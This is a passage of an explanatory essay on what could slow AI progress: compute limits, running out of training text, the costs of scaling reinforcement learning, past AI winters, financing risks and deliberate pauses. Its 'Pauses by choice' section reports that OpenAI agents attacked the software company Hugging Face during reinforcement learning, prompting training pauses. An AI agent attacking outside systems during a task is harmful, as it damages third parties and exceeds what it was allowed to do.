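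*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates what happens if algorithmic progress depends on computation because researchers need it for experiments. In its model, METR's time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and efficiency improves only as fast as computation for experiments allows. If computation grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long software tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

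We can apply the same rule to the illustrative calculation. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.4 times a year is about a fifth as fast as growth of 5 times a year. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, a hundredfold improvement takes 8.1 years instead of 3.2, so algorithmic progress still cushions the slowdown, but much less.

Strict proportionality is probably too pessimistic. The time horizon began to grow faster when reasoning models arrived, without a matching acceleration in training computation. The proportional model also assumes that experiments always need more chips, so AI can't speed up research by doing the thinking. If human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth of computation still reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

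The effect would also be delayed. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because they would use what they had more carefully. If growth in computation slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter expected AI progress to be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

### Running out of text

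Training models with more computation also requires more data. Epoch AI has estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of good public text and that developers will use it all up between 2026 and 2032.

The text needed to train a model grows more slowly than the computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that a modern model learns most efficiently from about 240 tokens per active parameter. (Many large models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token.) If a developer keeps to that ratio, the text must grow with the square root of computation, so 100 times more computation needs 10 times more text. A training run of 4 × 10^27 operations, possible in 2026, would need about 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^28, possible in 2028, would need about 1,400 trillion.

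Developers can train on the same text more than once. In experiments with much smaller collections, repeating text up to about five times was almost as good as using new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped. Five passes through 300 trillion tokens would just about cover the 2028 model. If only 100 trillion tokens are good enough to use, the model would need 14 passes, close to the 15 that still helped. The shortage should therefore reduce the gains from pretraining gradually, over several years.

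Models can also produce new training data. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers may replace scarce text "relatively smoothly" with records of AI systems acting in simulations and the real world. Training on such data works best where a program can check the results. For example, a developer can generate a million solutions to maths problems and train on the correct ones, but nobody can filter essays on foreign policy this way.

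Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score them, so it depends less on existing text. In 2025 it was unclear whether it taught models anything new. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training had mostly made models better at choosing solutions they could already find. However, the experiment used little training by today's standards, and models have since produced mathematical results that no person had found, so it is a poor guide to what more training can do.

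### Ord's doubts about reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that a method can teach new skills and still be too expensive to scale. He starts with two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. One shows the model's scores on a maths contest rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other shows them rising with more computation while answering. On Ord's reading, an improvement that takes 100 times more computation while answering takes about 10,000 times more in training, or twice as many factors of ten.

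He combines this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more computation while answering is worth about as much as 100 times more in pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, six instead of three, so a company would need a million times more of it to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining. That hundredfold increase is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next.

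Companies could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra computation because they did so little of it. If it uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to total training computation. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concludes that the early gains were real but that companies can't repeat them without using far more computation.

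Epoch AI's measurements are the best evidence against Ord's argument. It has estimated that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times more pretraining computation would have, and its capabilities index has risen much faster since then. Ord expects returns to fall later, so the early gains can't refute him. But the index was still on its new trend line in September 2026, two years after the first reasoning models, which suggests that returns have not yet collapsed. Ord's figures come from one early model on one kind of test, and companies may have improved their training methods since. They may also have spent much more to keep up this pace, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell.

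### When disappointment cut off the money

AI has lost much of its funding twice before, in periods now called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises. Methods that worked on small puzzles failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. Britain then ended support for AI research at most of its universities, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, also made deep cuts in the mid-1970s.

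The second winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the systems failed in situations the rules didn't cover. Many of the systems ran on specialised computers, and the market for those collapsed in 1987, once cheaper ordinary machines could do the job. DARPA also cut its funding again.

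In both cases, an unsolved problem led to a shortage of money. The problem alone might have slowed research gradually, but funders had expected much more and cut their support all at once.

AI now earns enough revenue that it no longer depends on a few government agencies, which makes a repeat of the 1970s less likely. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. The 1980s are a better comparison, because expert systems also had paying customers and the boom still ended. For investment to continue, customers have to keep finding AI worth its price, and revenue has to grow quickly enough to justify what companies have already spent.

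The sums are also far larger. In *Do Markets Have Enough Liquidity to Finance the AI Boom?*, a November 2026 column published in Arabic, Waters cites an estimate that data centres now in planning will cost an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year until 2032. That would burden the economy more than the railway boom of the late 19th century did. Waters also describes how the companies depend on one another. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, buys chips from Nvidia and rents computation to Anthropic, and all three report gross margins of 65% or more on this business. High margins help pay for expansion, but if the end customers spent less, every company in the chain would lose income.

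A funding cut would not take away the chips that companies already have. Suppose the world has been adding 2.5 times as much AI computing power each year as the year before, so that the latest year's chips make up about 60% of the total. If spending then stayed flat and chips improved by 49% a year, the total would still multiply by about 1.9 in the first year and 1.7 in the second. Even if spending halved, the total would multiply by about 1.4 in the first year. A new AI winter might therefore ruin investors quickly but slow research only over several years, unless bankrupt companies had to shut down their data centres.

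### Pauses by choice

In 2026, companies also deliberately slowed some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after further incidents, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

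These pauses are weak evidence about the limits of AI, since the companies had the chips and the methods to continue. At the current rate, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave Epoch AI's index about half a point lower than it would otherwise be, too little for anyone to notice. A long pause by one company would matter more, but its rivals could continue. A government order or an agreement among all the leading companies could slow progress dramatically, even without any technical obstacle.

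### How much warning each cause would give

| Cause | How quickly it would take effect | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows only as fast as the economy | over several years | companies' plans, debts and cash flow |
| Investors lose confidence | within months for new orders, years for computation | share prices and surveys, which often give false alarms |
| Power, memory or factories run short | over several years | order books and construction times |
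| Text runs out | over several years | size of training collections, where companies publish it |
| Reinforcement learning becomes too expensive | over one or two generations of models | companies' own tests, mostly secret |
| A company or government orders a pause | within days | serious incidents and political debate |

The physical limits are the easiest to forecast. A factory that will make chips in 2030 has to be under construction or close to it by 2027, so forecasters can estimate the maximum supply years ahead. Demand is much harder to predict. The fund managers who expect a cut in spending within six months may be right, but CSET's warning shows that well-informed people can expect a limit on computation to arrive years before it does.

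Several of these causes could also happen at the same time. If training text runs short and reinforcement learning becomes expensive around 2028, new models will improve less for each dollar just when companies need to borrow most. Investors might then withdraw before the physical limits take effect, and spending could fall suddenly, starting a slowdown that engineers had expected to be gradual.
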